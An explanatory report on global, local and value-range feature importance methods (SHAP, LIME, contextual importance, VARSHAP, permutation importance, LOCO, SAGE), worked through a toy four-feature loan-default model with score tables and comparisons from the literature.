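# Global, Local and Value-Range Feature Importance: Three Ways to Explain a Classifier

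## What does it mean to explain a classifier by its features?

Feature importance techniques explain a computer model's output in terms of the information the model receives. A classifier is a model that takes the description of a case and assigns the case to a class. For example, a bank's classifier sorts loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters, and a hospital's sorts patients by whether they have a disease. Each item in the description is a feature. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of 270 patients and 13 features, including age, type of chest pain and the result of a stress test, where the class to predict is whether a patient has heart disease. A learning algorithm finds the rule that links features to class by fitting it to past cases whose class is already known, and this rule is the model.

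A person can read a classifier's rule if it is a short formula. But many models in use are forests of decision trees or neural networks, which nobody can understand at a glance, so researchers have built methods that alter a model's inputs and record the effect on its output.

People want to know different things from such a probe. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, list the questions a clinical researcher is likely to bring, and three of them set the pattern for this whole subject:

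- Which features does the model rely on overall? Global importance gives one number per feature for the whole model. An example is permutation importance, the accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles a feature's values among the cases.
- What produced this particular prediction? Local attribution gives each feature a signed number for one case, as SHAP values do.
- Which values of a feature push toward a class? Value-range importance covers this, for instance with a partial dependence curve, which plots the average prediction as a feature takes one value after another.

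Global, local and value-range importance often differ on which features matter, and a model with four features is enough to show why.

### A loan classifier with four features

Suppose a bank wants to predict default and computes, for every applicant,

score = −0.5 + d + 4b + t × e

Here d is debt: −1 for low, 0 for middling, +1 for high, with a third of applicants at each level. Past bankruptcy, b, is 1 for the 2% of applicants who have one on record and 0 for everyone else. The loan term t is −1 for a short loan and +1 for a long one, and the employment type e is −1 for salaried and +1 for self-employed, each with equal chance. All four features are independent, so knowing one of them tells the bank nothing about the others. (No bank would design the t × e term this way. It is there because it makes one particular difficulty easy to see.)

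The score is in log-odds. If the model predicts default with probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%. The bank refuses the loan when the score is above 0, which means default is more likely than not. The cut-off of 0 is the threshold, and "refuse" or "approve" is the decision.

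With so few possible inputs, every score fits in a small table.

| Debt | No bankruptcy, t × e = −1 | No bankruptcy, t × e = +1 | Bankruptcy, t × e = −1 | Bankruptcy, t × e = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 (P) | 3.5 |
| Middling | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| High | −0.5 | 1.5 (Q) | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Each cell without a bankruptcy holds about 16.3% of applicants, and each cell with a bankruptcy holds a third of 1%. The mean score is −0.42. The bank refuses every applicant with a bankruptcy and a third of the rest, which is 34.7% of all applicants.

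The letters P and Q mark two applicants the bank refuses. P has low debt, a past bankruptcy, a long loan and a salaried job (t = +1, e = −1). Q has high debt, no bankruptcy, a long loan and is self-employed (t = +1, e = +1). Both score exactly 1.5, so the bank's output is the same for both, but they reach that score for almost entirely different reasons.

Explaining a classifier's score is different from explaining its decision. A bankruptcy adds 4 to any applicant's score. For a low-debt applicant with t × e = −1, it moves the score from −2.5 to 1.5, the probability of default from 8% to 82%, and the decision from approve to refuse. For a high-debt applicant with t × e = +1, it moves the score from 1.5 to 5.5 and the probability from 82% to just under 100%, but the applicant is refused either way. The bank could also raise its threshold to 1, which would cut refusals from 34.7% to 18.3%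 without changing any scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that split one prediction among its features, takes the score for a class as the quantity to split. This report does the same for the loan model unless it says otherwise.

Explaining a score of 1.5 also requires something to compare it with. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input should have been instead. The reference output is called the baseline, and it is usually the average prediction. P and Q each score 1.92 above the mean of −0.42, so a local attribution divides 1.92 points among the features of each.

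The baseline could instead be the score of a reference applicant. An applicant with the average value of every feature would also score −0.42 here, though no real applicant could have 0.02 bankruptcies or a loan term halfway between short and long. In nonlinear models, the average prediction generally differs from the prediction for the average input, so the choice of baseline changes the explanation.

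### What "without this feature" means

The natural way to find out what a feature contributed is to remove it and see what changes, but the formula has no value when b is missing. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, note that most models need all their features to make a prediction, so "removing" one always means simulating its absence. They counted 26 methods that do this, both local and global. By their account, the methods differ in how they simulate the absence, which output they measure, and how they summarize the results for a reader.

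The crudest simulation sets the feature to a fixed value such as zero. That is passable for debt, where 0 is an ordinary level, and odd for loan term, where no applicant has a 0. Most methods therefore fill the gap with values drawn from data and average the resulting predictions. Two ways of drawing dominate:

- Marginal replacement draws the missing values from the whole population, whatever the features that stay. If S is the set of features kept, the result is E[f(x_S, X_rest)], the average prediction with x_S held fixed and everything else drawn freely.
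- Conditional replacement draws only from cases that match the features kept. The result is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average prediction among cases that look like this one on S.

Papers often call these "interventional" and "observational". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses "marginal" instead of "interventional" because the intervention changes only the model's inputs, while "interventional" suggests a change in the world.

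Marginal replacement removes P's bankruptcy by keeping the other features fixed and drawing b from the whole population. 98% of draws give a score of −2.5 and 2% give 1.5, for an average of −2.42, which is 3.92 below P's original score. The same operation on Q gives 1.58, which is 0.08 higher than before because Q's clean record was lowering its score. Conditional replacement gives identical figures because the loan model's features are independent by construction, and Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the two methods coincide when features are independent.

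Real features are rarely independent. Suppose a model uses year of birth and year of leaving high school, and the applicant was born in 2000 and left school in 2018. Marginal replacement removes the school-leaving year by substituting one from another person in the data, who may have left school in 1978. The model then makes a prediction for someone who finished school 22 years before being born. Conditional replacement avoids this by taking the year only from people born in 2000.

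The example of the early graduate comes from Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), *Variable importance without impossible data*, which also describes patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic and people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. Nothing like these inputs appears in the training data, so the model's outputs for them are guesses, yet they count as much in the explanation as predictions for real people. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, regard this as a flaw in every importance measure that shuffles values without restriction. It can also be exploited. Mase and colleagues cite a 2020 attack in which an algorithm that treats real people unfairly appears fair, because the explanation uses its outputs at synthetic points, where it was built to behave well.

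Conditional replacement also has a defect, which Janzing and colleagues show with a simple model. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal. Take a case where both are 1, keep x₂ and replace x₁. Under conditional replacement, every matching case also has x₁ = 1, so the prediction rises from an average of ½ to 1, and x₂ appears to contribute even though the model never uses it. Marginal replacement leaves the prediction at ½ and gives x₂ no credit, which is correct as a description of the model.

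Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is conceptually right and that trying to improve on it with better conditional estimates is a mistake. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional replacement is consistent with the axioms of probability.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the purpose, and tested both on two tasks. On loans from the lending site LendingClub, they trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset up to ten of them in turn to their average values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster. On gene data, where they had simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, the conditional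 ranking found more of the 40. The loan result is partly to be expected, because marginal replacement measures something very close to the effect of resetting a model's inputs. Still, the two results together support using marginal replacement for questions about a particular model and conditional replacement for questions about patterns in the data that many models could have picked up.

How much the choice matters depends on how strongly the features are related. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tested how well several kinds of explanation could reproduce a model's predictions on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. How far the inputs were from being independent mattered more than which method was used, and the features in the real datasets were always dependent. The loan model is an unusually easy case in this respect, so impossible applicants can't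 be the cause of any conflict among its explanations.

### When the effect of one feature depends on another

One source of conflict is in the formula itself, where the same value of a feature can count in favour of one applicant and against another. P and Q both want a long loan. Removing the loan term lowers Q's score from 1.5 to 0.5 but raises P's from 1.5 to 2.5.

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, going from a short loan to a long one adds 2 to the score of a self-employed applicant and subtracts 2 from the score of a salaried one. Half the applicants are in each group, so the average effect is zero, even though the loan term changes every applicant's score.

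Fumagalli and colleagues measure an interaction as the effect of adding two features together, minus the effect of adding each alone. With no information about Q, the best available estimate is the mean, −0.42. Learning only Q's loan term or only Q's employment type leaves the estimate at −0.42, but learning both raises it to 0.58. The whole increase of 1 therefore comes from the interaction. For P, the same calculation gives −1. A method that must report one number per feature has to divide the interaction effect between the two features, and the formula doesn't specify how.

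Debt and bankruptcy do not interact in the score, where each adds its own amount regardless of the other, but the threshold makes them interact in the decision. Going from low to middling debt turns an approval into a refusal for an applicant with t × e = +1 and no bankruptcy. The same change makes no difference for an applicant with a bankruptcy, whom the bank refuses anyway.

### The model and the world

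Everything computed so far describes a formula. Bankruptcy adds 4 to P's score because the formula contains 4b. Changing b from 1 to 0 in the computer can't show whether going bankrupt makes people more likely to default later. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's true features from the numbers someone plugs into the algorithm. Those numbers mechanically cause the output, regardless of what causes what in the world.

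A feature can be important to a model without causing the outcome it predicts. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model to simulated data in which they knew every causal link. The model predicted well and gave five features weights of nearly equal size, about a third each, but three of the five did not cause the outcome. A model trained to predict uses any feature that helps, including consequences of the outcome.

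Even the sign of a contribution can mislead. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a measured value depends both on the condition to be predicted and on whether the person ate a carbohydrate-rich breakfast. The breakfast gets a negative attribution, probably because the model uses it to correct the measurement, but a careless reader might conclude that the breakfast protects against the condition. The attribution alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, so the reader also needs to know how such a breakfast affects the measurement.

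Molnar and colleagues allow a causal reading if the model predicts well and the other features include the right ones to adjust for, but the second condition is an assumption about how the data arose, and probing the model cannot confirm it. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a case from 2015 in which a risk model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to suffer complications. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. An explanation that showed asthma lowering the predicted risk would have described that model accurately and been useful to anyone checking it, so long as nobody took it for a fact about asthma.

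## What does a local attribution say about one prediction?

P and Q each score 1.92 above the mean, and a local attribution divides those 1.92 points among an applicant's four features.

A popular way to divide credit for a prediction among features comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn a sum together could share it fairly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied his solution to classifiers, treating feature values as the players and the change in the prediction as the sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the results SHAP values, for "Shapley additive explanations", and showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a baseline plus one number per feature.

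### SHAP values step by step

Suppose the bank learns P's features one at a time. Before it learns any, its best estimate of P's score is the mean, −0.42. The bank updates the estimate after learning each feature, using values drawn from the whole population for the features it doesn't yet know.

| Bank learns P's | Estimated score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | −0.42 | |
| Debt: low | −1.42 | −1 |
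| Past bankruptcy: yes | 2.5 | +3.92 |
| Loan term: long | 2.5 | 0 |
| Employment type: salaried | 1.5 | −1 |

Debt and bankruptcy would change the estimate by the same amounts wherever they came in the order. But loan term and employment type matter only in combination, so whichever comes later is assigned the whole −1. Shapley's solution averages each feature's contribution over every possible order. Four features can come in 24 orders, and loan term follows employment type in 12 of them, so each of the two features gets −0.5.

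As a formula, the SHAP value of feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the estimate when the bank knows only those features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With four features, it is 1/4 when S is empty or contains all three other features, and 1/12 otherwise. Learning P's loan term changes the estimate by −1 if S includes the employment type and by 0 if it doesn't. The four sets that include the employment type have weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2, so the loan term's attribution is again −0.5.

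When a feature has the same effect in every order, the sum reduces to the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is the formula Lundberg and Lee give for linear models. P's bankruptcy gets 4 × (1 − 0.02) = 3.92, and Q's clean record gets 4 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.08.

| Feature | SHAP value for P | SHAP value for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | −1 | +1 |
| Past bankruptcy | +3.92 | −0.08 |
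| Loan term | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Employment type | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +1.92 | +1.92 |

The bank refuses P because of the bankruptcy, even though P's other features all lower the score. It refuses Q because of high debt and because a long loan to a self-employed person raises the score.

### Why average over every order?

Removing one feature at a time and recording how far the prediction moves is simpler than computing Shapley values, but it can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. Hiding either value leaves the result certain to be 1, so the simpler method suggests that neither matters. Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging over the orders in which the values can be revealed. With both values hidden, the chance that the result is 1 is 3/4, and revealing either one raises it to 1. Each value comes first in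 half the orders, so each gets half of that increase, or 1/8.

The bank's decisions have the same structure. The bank refuses an applicant with high debt, a bankruptcy and t × e = +1, who scores 5.5, and it would still refuse if any one of those features were unknown. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the Shapley values for this decision are 0.42 for the bankruptcy, 0.10 for debt, and 0.07 each for loan term and employment type. Apart from rounding, they add up to the difference between this refusal (1) and the average refusal rate (0.347).

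Shapley proved that only one way of sharing satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

These conditions are enough to find the loan values without listing any orders. Additivity splits the score into d, 4b and t × e. The dummy condition and efficiency then assign all of d to debt and all of 4b to bankruptcy, and symmetry divides t × e equally between t and e. The equal split is a convention that the bank's formula doesn't require, though it is hard to think of a better one.

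Lundberg and Lee derive the same values from a slightly different list of conditions, including one they call consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. Some methods break this rule. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, examined a heuristic for decision trees that uses only the order in which the tree tests the features. They found that it gave too little credit to features near the top of the tree, and that a feature's attribution could fall after a change that made the feature clearly more important.

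Averaging over every order is slow when there are many features, because n features form 2ⁿ sets. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the values from a random sample of orders. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact method for tree-based models.

However, the uniqueness proof takes v as given, and v depends on what replaces the unknown features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko let an unknown feature take each of its possible values equally often. In the loan model, half of the imagined applicants would then have a past bankruptcy, instead of 2%. The baseline would rise from −0.42 to 1.5, which is also the score of both P and Q, so each applicant's attributions would add up to zero. P's would be −1, +2, −0.5 and −0.5, and Q's would be +1, −2, +0.5 and +0.5. Q's clean record would have the largest attribution of its four features in absolute value, although it has the smallest SHAP value when the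 reference is the real population.

### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach. Even if a model is too complicated to summarise as a whole, a simple model may imitate it well near one case. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case and run the model on each.
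2. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the case and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
3. Fit a linear model g that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², plus a penalty for complexity. Here f is the original model, and z′ records with a 1 or a 0 whether the copy keeps each element of the original case.
4. Report the coefficients of g as the explanation.

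For tabular data, the usual software first divides each numerical feature into four bins. A copy matches the case on a feature if both values fall into the same bin. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, point out that two cases in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, even if the model's outputs for them differ.

LIME as published approximates the probability of a class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a linear model can produce values outside 0 to 1, so it may be more natural to fit the log-odds. The coefficients then describe changes in log-odds, which relate less directly to the final decision than changes in probability do. The figures below come from fitting LIME to the loan score, so that they can be compared with the SHAP values.

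The usual software weights a copy by exp(−m/2ν²), where m is the number of features on which it differs from the case and ν is the width. With enough copies and a negligible penalty, Q's debt gets a coefficient of +1.5 and Q's clean record gets −4, whatever the width. The coefficient for Q's loan term depends on the width:

| Kernel width ν | LIME coefficient for Q's loan term |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.52 |
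| 1 | +0.49 |
| 1.73 | +0.17 |
| Very large | 0 |

Employment type gets the same numbers, and P's coefficients for both features are the negatives of these. With a narrow kernel, most of the weight goes to copies that are self-employed like Q, and a long loan raises their score. With a very wide kernel, salaried copies get equal weight and cancel the effect. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as the square root of 0.75 times the number of features, which is 1.73 here, so loan term would appear to hardly matter to a user who kept the default.

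LIME gives Q's clean record −4 and SHAP gives it −0.08. Both numbers are correct. They differ because LIME's coefficient is relative to having a bankruptcy, while the SHAP value is relative to the average record, which is almost clean.

The width can distort the explanation of even a very simple model. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) applied a simplified version of LIME to the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features have equally strong effects. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They later showed in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, with LIME's default weights, the width doesn't affect the explanation of a linear model, but the number of bins does. For a case in the middle of the data, going from four bins to five pushed every coefficient close to zero. With a nonlinear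 model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width varied.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width because all the coefficients shrink to zero at very small widths. At those widths, almost all the weight falls on copies that match the case on every feature, which leaves no variation to fit a slope to. But a large width also makes the explanation less local, and in the loan model it removes the loan term from the explanation.

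LIME's regression can also produce SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee proved that it does so with one particular set of weights. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of the case's values gets a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two gets 1/8. The weights for keeping none or all are infinite, which forces the fit through the baseline and the actual prediction. SHAP weights therefore do not favour copies close to the case, since a copy that shares only one value with it counts as much as a copy that shares three.

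### Influence and importance

A bankruptcy would raise Q's score from 1.5 to 5.5, so bankruptcy's small SHAP value of −0.08 doesn't mean that it hardly matters for Q. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, argues that SHAP and LIME measure influence, which people often mistake for importance. In his example of a student's average grade, a course's importance is the number of credits it carries, which is the same for good and bad students. Its influence depends on how the student's grade compares with a reference, such as the class average. If the student's grade equals that average, the course has zero influence, however many credits it carries.

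Främling's alternative, contextual importance and utility, varies one feature over its possible values, keeps the others fixed, and records the lowest and highest outputs, ymin(i) and ymax(i):

- Contextual importance: CI = (ymax(i) − ymin(i)) / (ymax − ymin), where the denominator is the range of the output when every feature can vary.
- Contextual utility: CU = (y − ymin(i)) / (ymax(i) − ymin(i)), where y is the actual output. It shows how close the current value comes to producing the highest output.

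The loan score runs from −2.5 to 5.5, a range of 8. Varying Q's bankruptcy moves the score between 1.5 and 5.5, so the contextual importance of bankruptcy is 4/8 = 0.5.

| Feature | CI for P and Q | CU for P | CU for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Past bankruptcy | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Loan term | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Employment type | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Importance is the same for both applicants, and only the utility differs. P's bankruptcy pushes the score as high as it can, while P's other features push it as low as they can. The reverse is true for Q.

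Contextual influence is CI × (CU − r), where r is a reference level, 0.5 by default. Q's clean record has an influence of 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25 of the range, or −2 points. This equals the Shapley value when half the population has a bankruptcy, because both calculations put the reference halfway between a clean record and a bankruptcy.

Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, calls the result for an entirely average case a "null explanation" because every influence may be zero, even though changing a feature could alter the output a lot. He suggests plotting importance and utility together to show how much changing each feature could improve or worsen the result. In one example, a model gave an eight-year-old boy travelling alone on the Titanic a 61% chance of survival, and the plot showed that having one sibling aboard could have raised the estimate.

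Contextual importance depends only on the model's highest and lowest outputs as a feature varies, so a value that one person in a million has counts as much as a common one. It can also require predictions for combinations of feature values that no person could have, as Främling acknowledges. Varying one feature at a time brings back the problem with "1 OR 1", so all four features have a contextual importance of zero for the decision on the applicant who scores 5.5. Främling's definition allows several features to vary together, which solves this if the user knows which ones to group.

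### Does a SHAP value describe what happens near the case?

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that SHAP and LIME fail to be local, and that neither related features nor inaccurate computation causes this failure. They propose that, at minimum, a local attribution should assign no importance to a feature that neither affects the output nor carries information about features that do.

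A model with two independent features, u and v, shows the difficulty. Its output is 4u if v is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The feature v is positive half the time, and u has a mean of 0. When u = 1 and v is below 0, the output is 0, and it stays 0 whatever u is.

The average output is also 0. Learning only that u = 1 raises the estimate to 2, because v still has an even chance of being positive. Learning only that v is negative leaves the estimate at 0, and so does learning both. If u comes first, it gets +2 and v gets −2. If v comes first, both get 0. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of +1 for u and −1 for v, even though u has no effect on this case.

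Changing the model's outputs elsewhere can change these SHAP values, even if its outputs near the case stay the same. If the 4 became 400, the SHAP values would be +100 and −100, but the output would still be 0 for every case with a negative v.

LIME also assigns importance to u. If u can only be −1 or +1, its coefficient is 3.3 at the default width and 0.95 at a width of 0.5. Contextual importance gives u a value of 0, which is the answer Amoukou and Brunel want.

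They prove that exact SHAP values can credit inactive features in any model made of separate linear pieces. Many neural networks are such models, including those built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. The bank's yes-or-no decision, which is constant on each side of the threshold, behaves similarly. The bank would refuse P at any level of debt, yet P's low debt has a SHAP value of −0.14 for the decision.

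Amoukou and Brunel also measured how often each method picks out the right features. In one test, the output was x₁ + x₂ when a sixth feature was at or below zero, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise, so each prediction depended on two features besides the sixth. Those two had the largest SHAP values 41% of the time. The rate was 53% for LIME and 97% for R-LOCO, Amoukou and Brunel's own method, which computes importance within groups of similar cases.

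The 41% is surprisingly low. In that model, an active feature's exact SHAP value is 0.75 times the feature's value, and an inactive feature's is 0.25 times. Ranking the four features by the size of their SHAP values should find about 80% of the active ones, so something other than the Shapley formula probably contributed to the result. Inactive features do get credit, so the basic objection holds, but the experiment may exaggerate how often this misleads anyone.

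Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to measure sensitivity. Štrumbelj and Kononenko defined their contributions as parts of the difference between one prediction and the expected prediction when no feature values are known. Under that definition, +1 and −1 make sense, because someone who knew only that u = 1 would expect an output of 2, and the negative v is the reason it is 0. An attribution that gave both features zero would also add up to the right total, but it would not explain why the output is 0 in this case when it is 4 in half of all cases with the same u.

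This is a good defence of the calculation, but a value of +1 for u still doesn't mean that changing u would change the output. An applicant who uses SHAP values to decide what to change can end up choosing a feature that makes no difference. The reply works better for SHAP than for LIME, because LIME was meant to describe the model near the case, and Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that a globally important feature may be unimportant locally.

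### VARSHAP

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) try to make Shapley values local. They vary unknown features slightly around the case instead of drawing them from the whole population. They also use the variance of the output instead of its average, so v(S) is how much the output still varies when the features in S are fixed. A feature is important if fixing it removes a lot of this variation. A parameter α controls the size of the neighbourhood, in which each feature's variance is α times its variance in the training data.

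If the neighbourhood in the two-feature example is small enough for v to stay negative, the output never varies and both features get 0. That satisfies Amoukou and Brunel's standard for u. Changing the 4 to 400 would make no difference.

In tests on artificial and real data, Gajewski and colleagues found that VARSHAP outperformed LIME and a common way of estimating SHAP values. But variance has no direction, so the method can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. For a linear model, the attribution is −w² times the variance of the perturbed feature, where w is the feature's coefficient, so it doesn't depend on the feature's actual value. If the loan features could vary continuously, debt would get −0.67α and bankruptcy −0.31α for both P and Q. Loan term and employment type would also get the same attributions for both applicants, so VARSHAP would explain P and Q identically.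 The user must also choose α, much as a LIME user must choose the kernel width.

To keep track of such differences, Sarpong and Commey's survey sorts local additive methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what reference to compare the case with, what path to follow from the reference to the case, which altered copies count as nearby, and what quantity to preserve when passing credit back through a network. They conclude that every method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. For Q's clean record, it would matter that −0.08 is in log-odds and that the reference is the whole population of applicants, because the same record contributed −2 against a different reference.

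### Separating what a feature does alone from what it does in context

In the two-feature example, the +1 for u is the average of +2 when v is unknown and 0 when v is known. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) proposes reporting both effects. The standalone effect is the average change in the prediction when a random case is given the explained case's value for one feature. The in-context effect is the average change when the explained case's own value for that feature is restored after being replaced with a random one. The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect.

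Q's loan term has a standalone effect of 0 and an in-context effect of +1, so its interaction effect is +1. Its SHAP value of +0.5 is halfway between the standalone and in-context effects. Q's debt has standalone and in-context effects of +1 each, so its interaction effect is 0.

Oh then labels each feature according to how it acts:

- Inactive: neither effect is large enough to matter.
- Standalone: the two effects are about the same.
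- Amplified: the other features strengthen the effect.
- Redundant: the other features weaken the effect because they can largely substitute for it.
- Gated: the other features weaken or switch off the effect without substituting for it.
- Reversed: the other features change the direction of the effect.

Q's debt is standalone and Q's loan term is amplified. In the two-feature example, u is gated, which describes it much better than +1 does.

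Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values are another way to separate out interactions. They assign credit to pairs of features as well as to single ones, so Q's +1 from loan term and employment type would appear as a joint effect. But Oh points out that you can't always tell what kind of interaction it is from its value. "1 OR 1" and "1 AND 0" both have an interaction of −1/4 when each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even though either 1 in "1 OR 1" is enough to make the output 1, while the 0 in "1 AND 0" stops the 1 from having any effect.

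On eight real datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its own, and its interaction effect changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. Oh doesn't claim to detect interactions better than existing methods do, and his method was slightly worse at finding interacting pairs in tests on fitted models. The labels worked about equally well when he computed them from Shapley interaction values.

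The labels still depend on a comparison with the population. By default, Oh treats an effect as too small to matter if it is smaller in size than a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. For the loan score, that threshold is 0.14. Q's clean record has an effect of −0.08 both alone and in context, so it is labelled "inactive", even though a bankruptcy would add 4 points to Q's score.

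## What does a global importance score measure?

A global importance score gives each feature one number for the whole model. Permutation importance, LOCO and SAGE measure how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature, while mean absolute SHAP measures how far the feature moves the model's output, whether or not that makes the predictions more accurate.

### Four families of scores

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, needs only a trained model and some cases with known labels (their correct classes):

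1. Measure the model's average loss on the cases. The loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction, such as 1 for each error.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases, leave everything else alone, and measure the loss again.
3. Subtract the first loss from the second. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

In symbols, the importance of feature j is

PFIⱼ = E[L(y, f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

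where L is the loss, y the label, x̃ⱼ the shuffled value and x₋ⱼ all the other features.

LOCO, or "leave one covariate out", deletes the feature from the data and trains a new model, f₋ⱼ, on what remains. The score is the difference in loss between the new model and the old one:

LOCOⱼ = E[L(y, f₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

The new model can make up for the missing feature by using the others, which a model with a shuffled column can't do. This method requires one extra round of training per feature.

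SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2020, applies the Shapley formula to the loss. For a set of features S, it averages the model's prediction over the features outside S and records the improvement over always predicting the average:

v(S) = E[L(y, f_∅)] − E[L(y, f_S(x_S))]

Here f_S is the averaged prediction when only the features in S are known, and f_∅ is the prediction when no features are known. The Shapley formula divides the total improvement among the features. SAGE has a marginal and a conditional version, which differ in how they replace the unknown features.

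Mean absolute SHAP takes the SHAP values of many cases, drops the signs, and averages them:

Iⱼ = (1/n) × Σ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that this formula never uses the true labels. Suppose the labels were coin flips, unrelated to any feature. The loan model would be right half the time with or without shuffling, so every permutation importance would be zero. The mean absolute SHAP values would stay the same. The SAGE values for the model's decisions, with squared error as the loss, would all be negative, because a confident prediction of a coin flip has a larger squared error on average than a prediction closer to 50%.

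Ewald and colleagues also advise computing accuracy-based scores on cases that the model didn't see in training. On the training cases, a feature of pure noise can look important.

An older kind of score, the impurity score, applies only to models built from decision trees. Each split in a tree separates the classes a little better, and a feature's impurity score is the total improvement from all the splits that use it. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the training algorithm already calculates these improvements. But it is biased towards features with many distinct values, because they offer more places to split and so more chances to fit noise. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) leaves impurity scores out of its analysis because, even with unlimited data, they don't converge to a meaningful property of the population.

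### The loan model's global scores

The accuracy-based scores need labels. If the labels are the bank's own decisions, the model starts with 100% accuracy and loses accuracy only when a decision changes.

Shuffling the loan term gives half the applicants a different term, which reverses the sign of t × e. This changes the decision for those with no bankruptcy and middling or high debt. People with that profile make up 65.3% of all applicants, so accuracy falls by half that, or 32.7 points. Shuffling employment type lowers accuracy by the same amount. Debt affects the decision only for the 49% of applicants who have no bankruptcy and t × e = +1. Shuffling debt moves 4/9 of them into or out of the low-debt group, which lowers accuracy by 21.8 points. Shuffling bankruptcy changes the record of 3.9% of applicants, and a third of those would be refused anyway, so accuracy falls by 2.6 points.

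LOCO gives lower figures for debt and bankruptcy because the new model adjusts to the missing feature. Without debt, the best rule refuses everyone with t × e = +1 and is wrong only about those of them with low debt and no bankruptcy, who make up 16.3% of applicants. Without the loan term, employment type is useless, and even the best rule loses the full 32.7 points.

| Feature | Permutation (points of accuracy) | LOCO (points of accuracy) | SAGE (squared error of the decision) | Mean absolute SHAP (score) |
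|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 21.8 | 16.3 | 0.072 | 0.667 |
| Past bankruptcy | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.010 | 0.157 |
| Loan term | 32.7 | 32.7 | 0.072 | 0.5 |
| Employment type | 32.7 | 32.7 | 0.072 | 0.5 |

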